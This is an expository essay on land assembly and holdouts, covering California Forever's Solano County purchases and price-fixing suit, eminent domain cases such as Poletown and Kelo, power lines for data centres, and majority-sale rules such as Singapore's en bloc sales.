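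Some projects benefit people who pay nothing for them. Suppose a site is worth $10 million to its owners and $9 million to a developer, but $15 million to society as a whole. No voluntary purchase will happen, secret or open. Kelly suggests that the government pay a subsidy after the developer has bought the land, because discussing it earlier would reveal the project. The developer would have to trust the government to pay. Kelly thinks developers could, since a town that broke its word would struggle to attract the next one.

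Secret buying may also make people suspicious of ordinary buyers, and owners may waste money finding out who is behind an offer. Kelly accepts this but argues that condemnation causes at least as much resentment.

Many projects need a zoning change or an environmental review, and a developer who applies before buying reveals the plan. Of the objections to secret buying, this one matters most for California Forever, and Kelly discusses it in a footnote. He suggests that the developer could apply after buying and resell the land if officials refuse. He admits that this is not entirely satisfactory but expects little trouble in practice, because a town willing to condemn land for a developer would probably also grant the permits.

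### Flannery Associates in Solano County

Flannery Associates, a company registered in Delaware, began buying farmland in Solano County, between San Francisco and Sacramento, in about 2018. By the end of 2023 it owned more than 60,000 acres, according to *Farmers Who Refused to Sell Land to California Forever Settle Suits*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED. That is more than four times the area of Rouse's whole town. Flannery had spent more than $800 million, an average of over $13,000 an acre.

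Flannery hid less than Disney had. Farmers came to know its name and could see that it was buying all the land it could and paying more than the market price, but they didn't know who was behind it or what the land was for. Flannery revealed its plans only in August 2023, as Local News Matters' *Suisun City Forever?* recounts. A group of technology billionaires backed its parent company, California Forever, which wanted to build a dense, walkable city. The city would need only 17,500 acres, and the rest of the land would hold a solar farm, batteries, farmland and protected open space.

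Flannery had so much land to choose from that it could do without many individual farms. It could also pay prices that ordinary farming would hardly justify. Some owners still refused to sell. Ian and Margaret Anderson, who raise sheep and grow grain on a farm more than a hundred years old, turned Flannery down when it first approached them in 2019. "It's about who we are and what we do," Ian Anderson told KQED. He said growing crops and raising livestock meant more to him than taking the money and starting again elsewhere.

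The Andersons kept the 1,500 acres they own by refusing to sell, but they also farm thousands of acres rented from relatives, neighbours and utilities. A landlord who sells to Flannery can leave a tenant farmer without the land the business needs to be profitable, and the tenant has no say in the sale. By 2024 the couple were unsure whether they could keep farming as the hills around them changed. This spillover on non-sellers resembles the one on the lane, but no one has measured its size in Solano County or whether fear of it persuaded anyone to sell.

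### The price-fixing suit

In May 2023, three months before it revealed the city, Flannery sued a group of landowners in federal court, alleging that they had conspired to raise their prices. There were 39 defendants, many of them farmers, including the Andersons. Flannery claimed $510 million. American antitrust law gives a successful plaintiff three times its loss, so the alleged loss was about $170 million.

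Flannery claimed that the owners had taken advantage of a buyer already offering more than the market price. It said they knew it was the only company buying land in the area and, instead of competing to sell, had shared private information about its offers and agreed on how much to hold out for. The owners replied that Flannery had no evidence of collusion and that they had simply decided not to sell. They also argued that their refusal helped competition, or at least didn't harm it, because it kept one company from gaining a monopoly over the county's land.

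Some of the owners discussed how much to sell for and when in emails and text messages, which gave Flannery's account some support. People who write such messages are probably waiting for a better price, and if Flannery had already offered more than the land was worth to them, their refusal was strategic. But the messages do not show the motives of all 39 defendants, and neighbours who get offers from a mysterious company are bound to discuss them. The Andersons may have been sincere about their reasons for staying even if other owners planned to sell later.

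On 28 March 2024 Judge Troy Nunley refused to dismiss the case. According to *Eastern District Of California Denies Motion To Dismiss Case*, a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, he held that the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade, applies to land as well as movable goods. He also held that Flannery had the right to sue even if it was trying to buy up the area, because that right depended on what the sellers had done, not on what the buyer wanted.

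Nunley then found that Flannery had described a plausible price-fixing agreement. At this stage of a case, the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides whether they justify going on to gather evidence. The messages made it plausible that certain defendants had agreed to coordinate, although none showed an explicit promise not to sell below a given price per acre. Nunley also cited the owners' similar behaviour, their shared motive for driving up prices, their exchange of confidential information and actions that seemed to go against their own interests.

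That last kind of evidence is hard to interpret when the goods are somebody's home or farm. Presumably the actions included turning down offers far above the market price. A company that refuses a very profitable sale may well be relying on its competitors to refuse too, but a farmer may refuse because she wants to keep farming, whatever her neighbours decide.

The ruling did not establish that the owners had fixed prices, that Flannery had overpaid as a result, or that anyone owed it money. It concerned an alleged agreement, so it did not require any owner to sell or stop an owner acting alone from asking a very high price. It also left open how the law would treat neighbours who agreed not to sell at any price. Antitrust law can also apply when competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, so a pact that sets no price could still be illegal.

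California Forever later described the ruling in stronger terms. Its spokesperson told KQED that the settlements were fair because the judge had found "some sort of agreement among defendants to fix the price of land". But the judge was assessing allegations that had not yet been tested at trial.

The case never went to trial. Ten defendants settled early in 2024, and another 13, including the Andersons, settled in a single week later that year, leaving three. The last two, Paul and William Dietrich, settled at the end of 2025, according to Daily Journal's *California Forever developer settles price-fixing lawsuit with final defendants* (2026). California Forever did not reveal the terms of its settlements with the larger groups, so it isn't clear how much money or land it gained from the suit.

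The settlements are weak evidence of who was right. Each member of a price-fixing conspiracy can be liable for triple the plaintiff's entire loss, so a farmer might settle even if he expected to win. The Andersons said in December 2023, before the judge had ruled on anything, that legal fees were using up their savings. They had stopped planning to buy equipment and were working out how to run a smaller farm.

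### One buyer and many sellers

The Sherman Act's ban on price fixing applies to agreements between separate parties. A single buyer can decide the most it will pay for each of a thousand parcels without agreeing with anyone, but separate owners must agree with each other to set a common price. Because they are competing sellers, that agreement may be illegal.

In Columbia, Rouse's five shell companies looked like competing buyers, and one lawyer coordinated their purchases. The companies all belonged to the same project, and courts generally treat a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as one actor. But if five neighbouring farmers had asked one lawyer to set their prices, they would have risked a suit like Flannery's.

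The law also limits buyers. Two rival developers who agreed not to bid against each other could be breaking it, and a single company can break it by getting or keeping a monopoly through unfair methods. But buying a lot of land from willing sellers doesn't normally count as an unfair method. Flannery could therefore say openly in its lawsuit that it wanted "contiguous assembled property under common ownership", while accusing the sellers of acting together.

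This is a problem for the pact that could have saved Ames, Boyd and Cole. The pact needed a penalty to hold, and a signed contract with a penalty is much better evidence of an agreement than a few text messages. Judges might be more lenient towards a pact to protect a neighbourhood than one to raise a price, but the owners would have to pay a lawyer to find out.

Neighbours who agree on what to charge a developer may break antitrust law. But the law generally does not punish them for jointly asking a government to reject his project or deny him permits, even if they also hope to get a better price.

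Flannery's suit helped produce such a campaign. The Solano County Farm Bureau and another farming association said the lawsuit was one of their biggest reasons for distrusting the company and opposing the city. Flannery might have won money from the owners in court, but it also needed their neighbours to vote for the city.

### Land without permission to build

Much of the land Flannery bought is zoned only for farming. A 1984 ballot measure requires county voters to approve rezoning, so the company needed a majority of voters as well as willing sellers. In 2024 it spent $9 million to put its plan on the November ballot. It withdrew the measure in July, after what the Vallejo Sun's *Suisun City manager addresses concerns about city's expansion plan* calls a "scathing impact assessment and dismal polling". Critics had complained about water, transport and public costs, and nearly all of them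 said the company was rushing. The company had kept the project secret for about five years and then wanted voters to approve it within 15 months.

Secrecy may have saved the company money on land, but it also delayed the public argument until after the company had spent the money. Kelly's suggestion that a developer could simply resell is harder to carry out at this scale. Flannery had been the only large buyer in the area and had paid more than the market price, so it would probably lose a lot of money if it tried to sell 60,000 acres to farmers.

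The company instead sought permission from Suisun City, a small town nearby with little money, which proposed to extend its boundaries to take in the site. This would change which local government made the decision. The Real Deal's *Suisun City proposes annexing California Forever city* (2025) noted that it would also avoid the need for approval from local voters. In October 2025 the company applied to Suisun City for permission to develop the land. According to CEQAnet's *Suisun Expansion Project*, an entry in the state's register of environmental reviews, the city would annex 22,873 acres. The company hopes to bring roughly 150,000 new residents there within 20 years.

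Annexation still requires the environmental report that people had asked for before the 2024 vote. Bay Nature's *A Hunger for Answers on California Forever's Environmental Impacts* (2026) reported that 38 people and groups had sent comments on what the report should cover, and California law requires the developers to address them. The city expected to publish a first draft in the autumn of 2026. In a new dispute over the site's purpose, the city manager of neighbouring Rio Vista raised the possibility of data centres, and California Forever replied that binding limits on power and water would rule them out.

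Meanwhile, the company hired two former leaders of the state senate to lobby for a faster environmental review (Wolffe and Yu, 2026, *Tech billionaires hire Democratic dealmakers in renewed push to build a Bay Area city*). By then its plans included a large shipyard, which would bring industrial jobs to the county with the highest unemployment in the Bay Area. A bill backed by Governor Gavin Newsom would have exempted 1,350 acres of waterfront from a new review and let the company rely on a report from 2008.

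The area's state legislators would not introduce California Forever's shipyard bill unless the county agreed. On 25 August 2026 the county's supervisors voted 3–2 against it, ending its chances for the year (Wolffe and Yu 2026, *Surprise Solano County vote kills California Forever's shipyard bill for this year*). A shipbuilder that the company had hoped to attract had already chosen Texas. The shipbuilder could use another site, but California Forever did not have that option because it had already bought its land in Solano County.

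The county could still reconsider after the vote. One of the supervisors who opposed the bill said it needed more work and that the county had time, and two others agreed to look at it again in 2027. Newsom predicted that the county would "inevitably" accept the development, but warned that "delay can be denial" when other places are competing for the same employers.

The company was doing better in Suisun City. It and the city completed the first phase of a deal over downtown property in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Suisun City, California Forever announce deal for first phase of downtown property sale* (2026). Mayor Alma Hernandez, who has called the jobs and housing a "generational opportunity", led four rivals in the first results of the November election, as Jones (2026) reported in *Early results show Hernandez likely to keep Suisun mayoral seat*.

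At the end of 2026 California Forever owned an area about twice the size of San Francisco but still had no permission to build a city on it. The farmers who refused to sell had kept some parcels, but the rules on zoning and environmental review had delayed the whole project. If the $800 million could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere, each year of delay costs the investors about $40 million. A developer who had borrowed the money might have had to sell by now, but California Forever's backers are rich enough to keep the land and apply again.

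## Eminent domain: taking land from owners who refuse

California Forever couldn't force the Andersons to sell, because private companies can't normally take land. Governments can, but the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a "public use" and "just compensation".

### How a taking works

Legislatures decide who holds the power of eminent domain. According to Munch's *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain* (1976), most states had given it to almost every level of government, many regulated industries, and some educational and medical institutions. Mills, canals and railways were among the first to get it. Manufacturers and suburban developers also need to assemble land but had not received the power themselves.

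A body with the power of eminent domain must first try to buy the land. If the owner rejects its highest offer, it can condemn the property, which means asking a court to order the sale and set the price. Owners can argue that the project isn't a public use, but they are unlikely to show that the planners should have chosen a different parcel. To do that, according to Munch, they would have to prove that the body acted unconstitutionally, fraudulently or abusively.

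The meaning of "public use" has widened over time. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954) the Supreme Court let Washington clear a run-down district, including a department store in good condition. In *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) it let Hawaii transfer land from a few large landlords to their tenants. A taking now needs only a public purpose, and federal judges mostly let legislatures decide what counts as one.

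Just compensation normally means fair market value, which appraisers estimate from sales of similar properties. It excludes any extra value the property has to its owner. People who aren't trying to sell their home usually value it at more than the market price, since otherwise they would have reason to sell, so paying them market value leaves most of them worse off. *Fairness and Equity, or Judicial Bait-and-Switch?* (2011), by a lawyer with forty years in the field, quotes a definition under which "just compensation is less than full compensation".

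Owners often receive other payments too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Replacement, not Market, Value* points out that a 1971 federal law and similar state laws entitle many displaced people to relocation assistance, which legal scholars tend to overlook. This money helps with the cost of moving and finding another home, but it doesn't compensate for losing neighbours or a house that has been in the family for generations.

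A law-and-economics text published by FindLaw bases the case for eminent domain on the holdout problem, in projects such as highways. It rejects some people's argument that eminent domain is justified because it stops owners from refusing a "reasonable" price. According to the text, an owner's attachment to the land is a real value, and the right to refuse protects it.

### Bargaining under the threat

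Most owners never reach court, but the prices they accept depend on what a court would do. Suppose a woman values her house at $650,000. Its market value is $500,000, and both she and the city expect a court to award that amount. Compared with settling, going to court would cost the city an extra $30,000 and her an extra $50,000. The city would therefore pay up to $530,000 to settle, and she would accept as little as $450,000. In Munch's model they split the difference:

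settlement price = expected award + ½ × (taker's extra court costs − owner's extra court costs)

The price is $490,000, and the owner's own valuation of $650,000 doesn't affect it. She would have refused that offer from a buyer who couldn't condemn the house, but the land records show an ordinary sale. A count of court cases therefore understates how often eminent domain overrides a refusal.

The threat of eminent domain also makes waiting for a better price pointless, because the last owner can't demand extra for completing the site if a court will set the price. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, sellers facing a forced sale refused far fewer profitable offers.

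A threat of condemnation that lasts for years can lower a property's market value. Tenants avoid a building that the city may soon demolish, and landlords stop repairing it. Courts award the market value on the day the taker files its petition, and the taker chooses the day. Munch estimated that one more tenant raised the price of a typical Chicago property by at most 5 to 10 per cent, so a city has some reason to wait until buildings empty. But she found no evidence that condemnation kept prices from rising while the city assembled its sites.

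### Poletown

In 1980 General Motors wanted a site for a new car plant, and the cities of Detroit and Hamtramck set out to clear a working-class neighbourhood called Poletown. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *Michigan Legal Milestones*, most residents agreed to sell, while a small group staged sit-ins and went to court. The agreements are weak evidence of whether residents wanted to leave, since the city could condemn the homes of those who refused.

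The Michigan Supreme Court heard *Poletown Neighborhood Council v City of Detroit* on 3 March 1981 and ruled for the city ten days later, by five votes to two. The majority held that creating jobs and strengthening the local economy was a public purpose, and that the benefit to General Motors was incidental. The city then demolished the neighbourhood, which had more than 1,000 homes and 600 businesses according to *Landmark Eminent Domain Abuse Decision*, a statement by the Institute for Justice, a legal group that campaigns against such takings. Other accounts put the number of businesses at about 140.

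General Motors did build the plant, which opened in 1985, but it employed far fewer than the roughly 6,000 people the company had promised.

In 2004 the Michigan Supreme Court unanimously overruled its Poletown decision in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock*. The county had bought most of the land for a business park near Detroit's airport and wanted to condemn 19 parcels whose owners wouldn't sell. The court held that a private company's pursuit of profit was not a public use just because it helped the economy. It still allowed takings for private projects such as railways, which need a continuous strip of land and can't easily be built without forcing owners to sell.

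### Kelo and the empty lots

A year later the federal Supreme Court took a more permissive view. New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, had approved a plan in 2000 for offices, shops and housing in its Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, next to a research centre that the drug company Pfizer was building. The city expected the project to create more than 1,000 jobs. Most owners sold, but nine, who owned 15 properties, refused. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, had lived in her house since she was born there in 1918. The city did not claim that any of the 15 properties was in poor condition.

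In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the city by five votes to four. The majority held that economic development was a public purpose, and trusted the city's plan because it covered the whole area and did not just hand one person's house to another. Justice Kennedy, who joined the majority, added that a taking meant to favour a particular company, with only a pretence of public benefit, would still be illegal. Justice O'Connor warned in dissent that "nearly all real property is susceptible to condemnation on the Court's theory".

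The city won the land, but it went undeveloped for many years. The developer couldn't find financing and abandoned the project, leaving an empty lot, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Kelo v. New London*. In 2009 Pfizer announced that it was leaving too. The court had asked whether the plan had a public purpose but had not required the city to show that anyone would carry it out.

### What changed after Kelo

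Surveys found that 80 to 90 per cent of Americans disagreed with the ruling. All but five states then changed their laws or constitutions (Levine-Schnur and Wagner, 2025, *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*). Some states banned takings for economic development outright. Many others still allowed governments to take "blighted" property, and some defined blight so loosely that their new laws prohibited very little.

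New York passed no such law, although legislators proposed at least 17 bills, so it can show what a government does without new restrictions. Levine-Schnur collected records of New York City's takings from 1991 to 2019 and sorted them by purpose. After *Kelo*, the likelihood of a taking for economic development fell by 90 per cent. The city still started six or seven projects a year that involved takings, but more of them were for traditional public uses such as roads and schools.

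Levine-Schnur and Wagner think public anger was enough to change the city's behaviour. They also acknowledge that New York may have run out of suitable projects, or that new historic districts may have ruled some out. The numbers are small and come from only one city. Still, a fall in takings elsewhere can't simply be credited to a state's new law, since takings fell in New York without one.

Levine-Schnur and Wagner also checked whether the city's development takings had produced jobs. Using business records from 1997 to 2024, they compared redeveloped parcels with parcels 200 to 400 metres away, and looked for effects on other land nearby. Employment and the number of businesses fell slightly on the redeveloped parcels, but neither change was statistically significant. These results don't support the kind of forecast on which New London relied, though they don't prove that there was no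 benefit, especially with so few projects. An earlier study by Kerekes and Stansel, which they cite, found no evidence that states with more takings for private development collected more tax.

### What owners were paid

Munch studied nearly 800 properties that Chicago bought for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. She estimated each one's market price from assessed values and sales in similar parts of the city, and compared it with what the city paid.

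On average the city paid 39 per cent more than her estimate of a property's value, but owners of cheap property got less than it was worth. A parcel worth $7,000 brought its owner about $5,000, while the owner of one worth $13,000 roughly broke even. The owner of a $40,000 property might get two or three times its value. In the four zoning classes she examined, a property worth 10 per cent more brought about 13 to 23 per cent more.

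Munch's explanation is the cost of going to court. Every case takes a minimum number of hours, so even a cheap lawyer may cost too much for someone defending a small house. The city could combine similar parcels in one case and use each ruling as a precedent for the next. The owner of an expensive property could afford a better lawyer than the city's. Court awards rose more steeply with property value than settlements did, which fits this explanation, but the margins of error overlapped. Her estimates of market value were also rough, and in one zoning class they explained only 15 per cent of the variation in what the city paid.

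No large study followed for three decades. In *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements*, Chang (2010) used about 80,000 sales to estimate the market value of 430 properties whose owners had settled with New York City between 1990 and 2002. More than half of the owners received less than market value, about 40 per cent received more, and fewer than 10 per cent received roughly market value. Many payments were below half or above one and a half times the estimate. Nothing in the data predicted which owners would do well, so Chang did not find Munch's pattern of poor owners losing and rich ones gaining. Chang blames inaccurate and easily biased appraisal methods.

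Chang (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City*, found that judges usually sided with the city when owners went to court over compensation. In the 27 cases where market value could be estimated, every owner had claimed more than that value. Many of the city's offers were also above market value, but they were closer to it than the owners' claims or the court's awards were.

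These studies all compare payments with market value. They can't show whether an owner who received 120 per cent of it would have sold voluntarily at that price or refused at any price.

### Too many takings, or no project at all

Market-value compensation can lead a government to take too much land. Suppose a city is extending a car park along a row of five houses, each with a market value of $300,000:

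| House | Worth to the owner | Added value of the car park | City's gain if it pays $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $300,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 |
| Second | $350,000 | $420,000 | $120,000 |
| Third | $400,000 | $390,000 | $90,000 |
| Fourth | $450,000 | $360,000 | $60,000 |
| Fifth | $500,000 | $330,000 | $30,000 |

The city gains from taking each house, so it takes all five. But only the first two are worth more as parking than as homes, so taking the other three destroys $270,000 of value. This example illustrates Munch's argument. If bargaining cost nothing, the owner of the fifth house would pay the city a little over $30,000 to leave her alone, but negotiating with a government is costly and complicated.

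Takings do more harm when owners' valuations differ widely. Such differences also make voluntary assembly harder, because a site is more likely to include an owner who wants far more than the market price. Munch concluded that takings are likely to do the most harm where the market also works badly, and that nobody had shown eminent domain to be more efficient than the market.

A project that promises jobs and taxes doesn't necessarily raise total welfare either. In a later paper that Levine-Schnur and Wagner summarise, Miceli and Segerson found that takings for economic development can do so only if the housing or labour market already has some defect, such as unemployment, and even then they may not. McDonald (2020), in *What is Public Use?*, suggests testing such projects by asking whether a market has failed and whether the benefits exceed the costs.

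The case for eminent domain is strongest when a project needs land from many owners along a fixed route. In Shavell's model, voluntary purchase works better when there are few owners, because the government then learns something useful from a refusal about how much they value the land. With hundreds of owners along a power line, somebody is almost certain to refuse even a very good project. A utility can't avoid this problem by buying the land secretly, because it has to publish its route to get approval.

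But even fixed routes have some flexibility. Garnett's *The Neglected Political Economy* discusses evidence that planners moved Chicago's freeways in the 1950s to avoid Catholic churches. A determined parish may have been able to divert a freeway when a single household could not, though the freeway presumably went through another neighbourhood instead.

### Mount Pleasant: from Foxconn to Microsoft

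In 2017 the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn agreed to build a $10 billion display factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and said it could employ up to 13,000 people. To assemble the site, the village offered many homeowners 140 per cent of their home's market value and paid owners of large farms about $50,000 an acre, several times the usual price of farmland. It also told homeowners that it could take their property for road works if they refused. In June 2018 the village board declared the area blighted. Wisconsin's law after *Kelo* generally forbids taking unblighted property for a private company, so owners had reason to see the declaration as preparation for condemnation.

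Most of the owners sold, and dozens of houses were demolished. Foxconn then built much less than it had planned. Its revised 2021 contract with the state called for $672 million of investment and 1,454 jobs. In 2023, Microsoft began buying large parts of the unused land for data centres, which it now uses for AI.

Some owners would probably have accepted the village's prices without the threat of eminent domain, so the case can't show how many sales the threat caused. But Microsoft didn't have to persuade dozens of households to leave. Courts judge a taking by its purpose at the time, and owners who sold under threat usually have no right to reclaim their land if the original project fails. Land that a village assembled for a factory can therefore pass to a technology company without anyone asking whether a data centre would have justified the threat.

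### Power lines for data centres

A company that wants land for a data centre can usually look elsewhere if an owner refuses. If it asked a city to condemn the land, the city would have to justify the taking as economic development, and many states restricted such takings after *Kelo*. Power companies have their own right to take land because they serve the public, and those restrictions mostly did not change that right. A farmer may therefore be able to refuse a data-centre developer but not the utility that supplies the data centre's electricity.

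Georgia Power needs more than 300 parcels for a planned 35-mile transmission line between Ashley Park and Wansley, south-west of Atlanta. The company estimates that 70 to 80 per cent of the line's power would help to serve data centres, according to CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026). The rest would go to growing demand from homes and other businesses. *‘My childhood home is being taken’* (Hong, 2026) reported that nearly 30 residential properties are on the route. A spokesperson for the utility told Hong that it was "not in the data center business".

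Ansley Brown, whose mother owned one of the houses, campaigned against the taking on Instagram, and her congressman arranged a meeting with the utility. Her mother then reached an agreement on undisclosed terms. By July 2026 Georgia Power said it had nearly finished its negotiations and hoped to start construction as early as 2027. Publicity may have won the family better terms, but there is no sign that it changed the line's route. In another Georgia dispute, a family with no plans to sell was resisting the utility's attempt to get part of the family's cattle pasture for a substation, according to WSB-TV's *Family fights Georgia Power substation moving onto cattle farm* (2026).

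Maryland landowners tried to stop the Piedmont Reliability Project, a proposed 67-mile power line across three counties, by keeping surveyors off their land. PJM, which runs the regional grid, chose the power company PSEG to build the line. PSEG says it is needed because power plants are closing and demand is growing, partly from data centres. Many residents think it is mainly for data centres in northern Virginia. "They want to use Maryland as an extension cord," said Betsy McFarland, whose three acres lie on the route (Scotten, 2025, *As AI drives up electricity demand, rural residents get caught*).

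State agencies reviewing the power line said they needed more surveys, so owners who refused entry could delay the approval. Maryland law lets bodies with the power of eminent domain enter private land. PSEG had applied for that power but did not yet have it. In June 2025 a federal judge let its surveyors in anyway. An appeals court upheld the order in August 2026 because PSEG was likely to have the necessary authority, according to WCBM's *Baltimore County landowner's family legacy caught in power line court fight* (2026).

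On 4 November 2026 dozens of Maryland landowners asked the US Supreme Court to review a case about surveys of their land for a power line that PSEG wants to build (Focal News, *Maryland Landowners Ask Supreme Court to Block Power Line Surveys*, 2026; Willis, *Opponents of controversial Maryland power line ask Supreme Court*, 2026). Their petition concerns only the surveys, and the state's Public Service Commission had not yet decided whether PSEG could build the line. By then, surveyors had entered Joanne Frederick's farm six or seven times, Focal News reported. The farm had belonged to her great-grandparents, and she bought it back in 2020.

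People near a power line can also suffer losses without having to move. A utility often takes only an easement, a right to run wires across land that the owner keeps. In the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Eminent domain triggers stress, anxiety in hotbed of data center activity* (2026), a mother worried that her property would lose value and that electromagnetic fields might harm her baby. An owner can claim compensation for the damage an easement does to the rest of her land, but a neighbour whose land the wires don't cross usually gets nothing.

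Before a utility can take land for a major power line, it generally has to convince state regulators that the line is needed. In September 2026, West Virginia regulators refused to delay their review of the MidAtlantic Resiliency Link, proposed by the energy company NextEra (Walton, *West Virginia regulators reject delay in review of NextEra's MARL project*, 2026). At hearings in October, two of the three commissioners questioned whether the state needed the line (News and Sentinel, *PSC questions local property and rate impacts of grid expansion*, 2026). Unlike the owners along the route, those two could stop the line by voting against it.

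## Rules that let owners decide as a group

If a law or contract lets landowners decide together, they can vote down the sale of their block, much as West Virginia's commissioners can vote down a power line. Ames, Boyd and Cole would stop the sale whether a decision on the joint price required unanimity or a majority, because even an equal split of the buyer's whole 225 would pay each owner only 75 for a home worth 100.

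If a majority of owners can refuse an offer on everyone's behalf, it can usually also accept one. Suppose the ten owners on the city block are bound by any sale that eight of them support. The developer offers $600,000 a house. Nine owners want to accept, but the tenth truly would not leave for less than $3 million. She has to sell anyway, even though the ten houses are worth $7.5 million to their owners and only $7 million to the developer. The vote counts the owners who want to sell but doesn't measure how much the others would lose.

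The rule also has to set how owners divide the money. The second developer, who values the block at $4.5 million, can't afford to pay all ten owners the $500,000 that each house is worth to its owner. But under simple majority rule he could offer six of them $600,000 each and the other four $200,000 each. The six would vote to sell, the four would lose $300,000 each, and the developer would keep $100,000. Requiring an equal price for equal houses prevents this.

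### Land assembly districts

Heller and Hills designed land assembly districts to give neighbours a joint veto but not individual ones. A public authority would approve the district's boundaries. Landowners would then vote on offers for the whole district, in proportion to the property they held. If a majority accepted, the district could condemn the land of anyone who still refused to sell. If a majority declined, the government could not condemn the neighbourhood for the project.

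Owners would share the price in proportion to their holdings. A dissenter could opt out of the deal and have a court set the fair market value of her land, but she could not keep the land.

On the ten-house block, a district that bargained for half of the $2 million gain would get each owner $100,000. But it could still lose the deal by asking for too much.

Officials can decide the result by choosing where to draw the district's boundary. If seven of the ten owners on one street want to sell and all ten on the next street want to stay, a sale would pass in a district covering only the first street and fail in one covering both. Voting by property also gives a landlord with five houses more weight than a family with one, even though the landlord wouldn't lose a home. Tenants could lose theirs without having a vote. No American state seems to have adopted the proposal, so nobody knows how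 serious these problems would be.

### Schemes that count the size of each loss

Economists have looked for rules that account for how much each owner wants to stay. Tideman and Plassmann favour self-assessment, in which owners pay a charge based on the price they state, as in DeSantis and colleagues' experiment with declared assessment. If a house has a 10 per cent chance of being part of a project, adding $100,000 to the stated price would bring the owner $10,000 on average, and a charge of 10 per cent of the stated price would cancel that gain. But an owner like Gladys Rife would then have to pay the charge to refuse to sell.

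Kominers and Weyl (2010) point out in *Concordance among Holdouts* that fully respecting every seller's right to refuse eventually eliminates all trade as the number of sellers grows. They propose instead to divide the buyer's payment by shares fixed in advance and to tax owners whose answers leave the others worse off.

In a simple version of this idea, the developer offers $6 million for ten houses, or $600,000 each, and each owner reports a value. Nine report $500,000 and the tenth reports $3 million. The total is more than the offer, so there is no sale. The other nine would have gained $900,000 between them, so the tenth owner pays that amount as a tax for blocking the sale. If the house is really worth $3 million to her, she is still better off paying the tax than selling. If she was bluffing and it is worth only $500,000 to her, she ends up $1 million worse off than if she had sold.

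If the house is worth $900,000 to her, the sale goes through and she loses $300,000. She could stop it only by overstating the house's value to her and paying the larger tax. Kominers and Weyl accept such losses. The later version, *Concordance Among Holdouts* (Kominers and Weyl, 2011), guarantees each owner at least the best estimate, based on other people's information, of what her property is worth to her. That estimate will be too low for someone unusually attached to her home. Owners also need enough cash to pay the tax.

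Chaturvedi (2020), in *Fairness and partial coercion in land assembly*, adds the requirement that every owner get the same price per unit of area. This prevents a buyer from winning a majority's consent by paying them more and the minority less, but it protects property rights only in aggregate, so an individual owner can still lose.

### Majority sales in Singapore

Governments have mostly chosen simpler rules, with a fixed threshold and some protection for the people who voted no.

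| Place | Who must agree | What a dissenter receives |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, private developments | Owners of 80%, or 90% if it is under ten years old; a 2026 law lowers this to 70% at age 40 and 65% at age 60 | A share of the price under a formula the owners approve |
| New South Wales, flats | 75% of owners | At least market value |
| Hong Kong, old buildings | A buyer who already owns 80%, or as little as 65% in some districts | A share of the price at auction |
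| Japan, land readjustment by an owners' association | Two-thirds of owners, with two-thirds of the land | A smaller, reshaped plot nearby |

Since 1999, Singapore has let a majority sell a whole private development. The owners elect a committee, which collects signatures for a sale agreement. Owners who object can go to a tribunal and then to the High Court.

Before 1999 every owner had to agree to a collective sale, but developers bought S$1.12 billion of property this way in 1997 alone, according to Ang, writing for Singapore Management University. So unanimity was less of an obstacle than theory might suggest, at least when prices were attractive. The government had also begun to let developers build more densely on some sites. Lum, Sim and Malone-Lee (2004), in *Market-led policy measures for urban redevelopment in Singapore*, found that this incentive and the later majority rule together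 brought more land to market between 1994 and 2000.

Demand has also mattered a great deal since then. In July 2018 the government raised taxes on developers' land purchases and tightened mortgage limits. Collective sales dropped sharply after 2018, according to The Edge Singapore, although the main threshold stayed at 80 per cent.

A few owners can still block a sale when support is close to the threshold. At Pine Grove, a development of 660 flats, 78 per cent of owners agreed in 2018 to sell for S$1.72 billion. Terence Lian, the sale's marketing agent, told Leong (2026), in *En bloc reforms may spark more deals*, that a small group held out for S$1.86 billion and the attempt failed. That looks like strategic refusal, though Lian had a professional interest in a lower asking price. He also said that unrealistic prices had caused more failures than developers' lack of interest.

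At other developments, the majority doesn't want to sell. Leong (2026) reports in *En bloc reforms welcomed, but concerns raised over timeline* that Laguna Park's fifth attempt won less than 50 per cent support. EdgeProp's *How to spot the next en bloc* used a statistical model and found that sales succeeded more often in older and smaller developments, and where new flats nearby sold for much more than the asking price. The higher success rate in smaller developments matches the laboratory finding that buyers do worse with more sellers.

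### What dissenters receive

A Singaporean owner can block a majority sale if her share of the proceeds would be less than she paid for the flat, after allowing for stamp duty and legal fees. The rule protects owners only from financial loss, so it gives little help to somebody who bought cheaply decades ago. In one case, two owners who would have preferred to stop the sale faced losses of about S$94,000 each, and the High Court let the developer make up the difference.

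New South Wales guarantees market value instead. In one case, the court accepted that a building was worth A$81.8 million as a whole but only A$64.2 million as separate flats. Paying owners only the separate value of their flats would have left out more than a fifth of the whole building's value. The law therefore also requires owners to share the actual proceeds in proportion to their holdings.

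Even a majority can sell too cheaply. The owners of Regent Garden in Singapore agreed to sell for S$34 million and later learned that the site was worth S$40 million to S$42 million. The developer also paid six objectors about S$2 million in total to drop their objections. The majority tried to cancel the sale, but the Court of Appeal upheld it and found nothing illegal in the side payments. Owners who held out did better than those who signed early, so the ruling gives owners in later sales a reason to hold out for more money.

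In 2009 the same court ruled that sale committees must act in the interests of all owners and seek the best price. Zhang Wei, Jianfeng Hu and Kelvin Low compared sales before and after the decision. Before the ruling, flats in collective sales sold for 14 per cent more than similar flats in a type of development not eligible for such sales, Ang reports. After the ruling, the premium rose to 25 per cent. The comparison group helps rule out a general rise in prices, although other changes in demand for redevelopment sites could explain part of the increase. The premium is also a poor measure of how owners who wanted to stay fared, because it doesn't include the value they placed on their homes.

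### Lower thresholds and repeated votes

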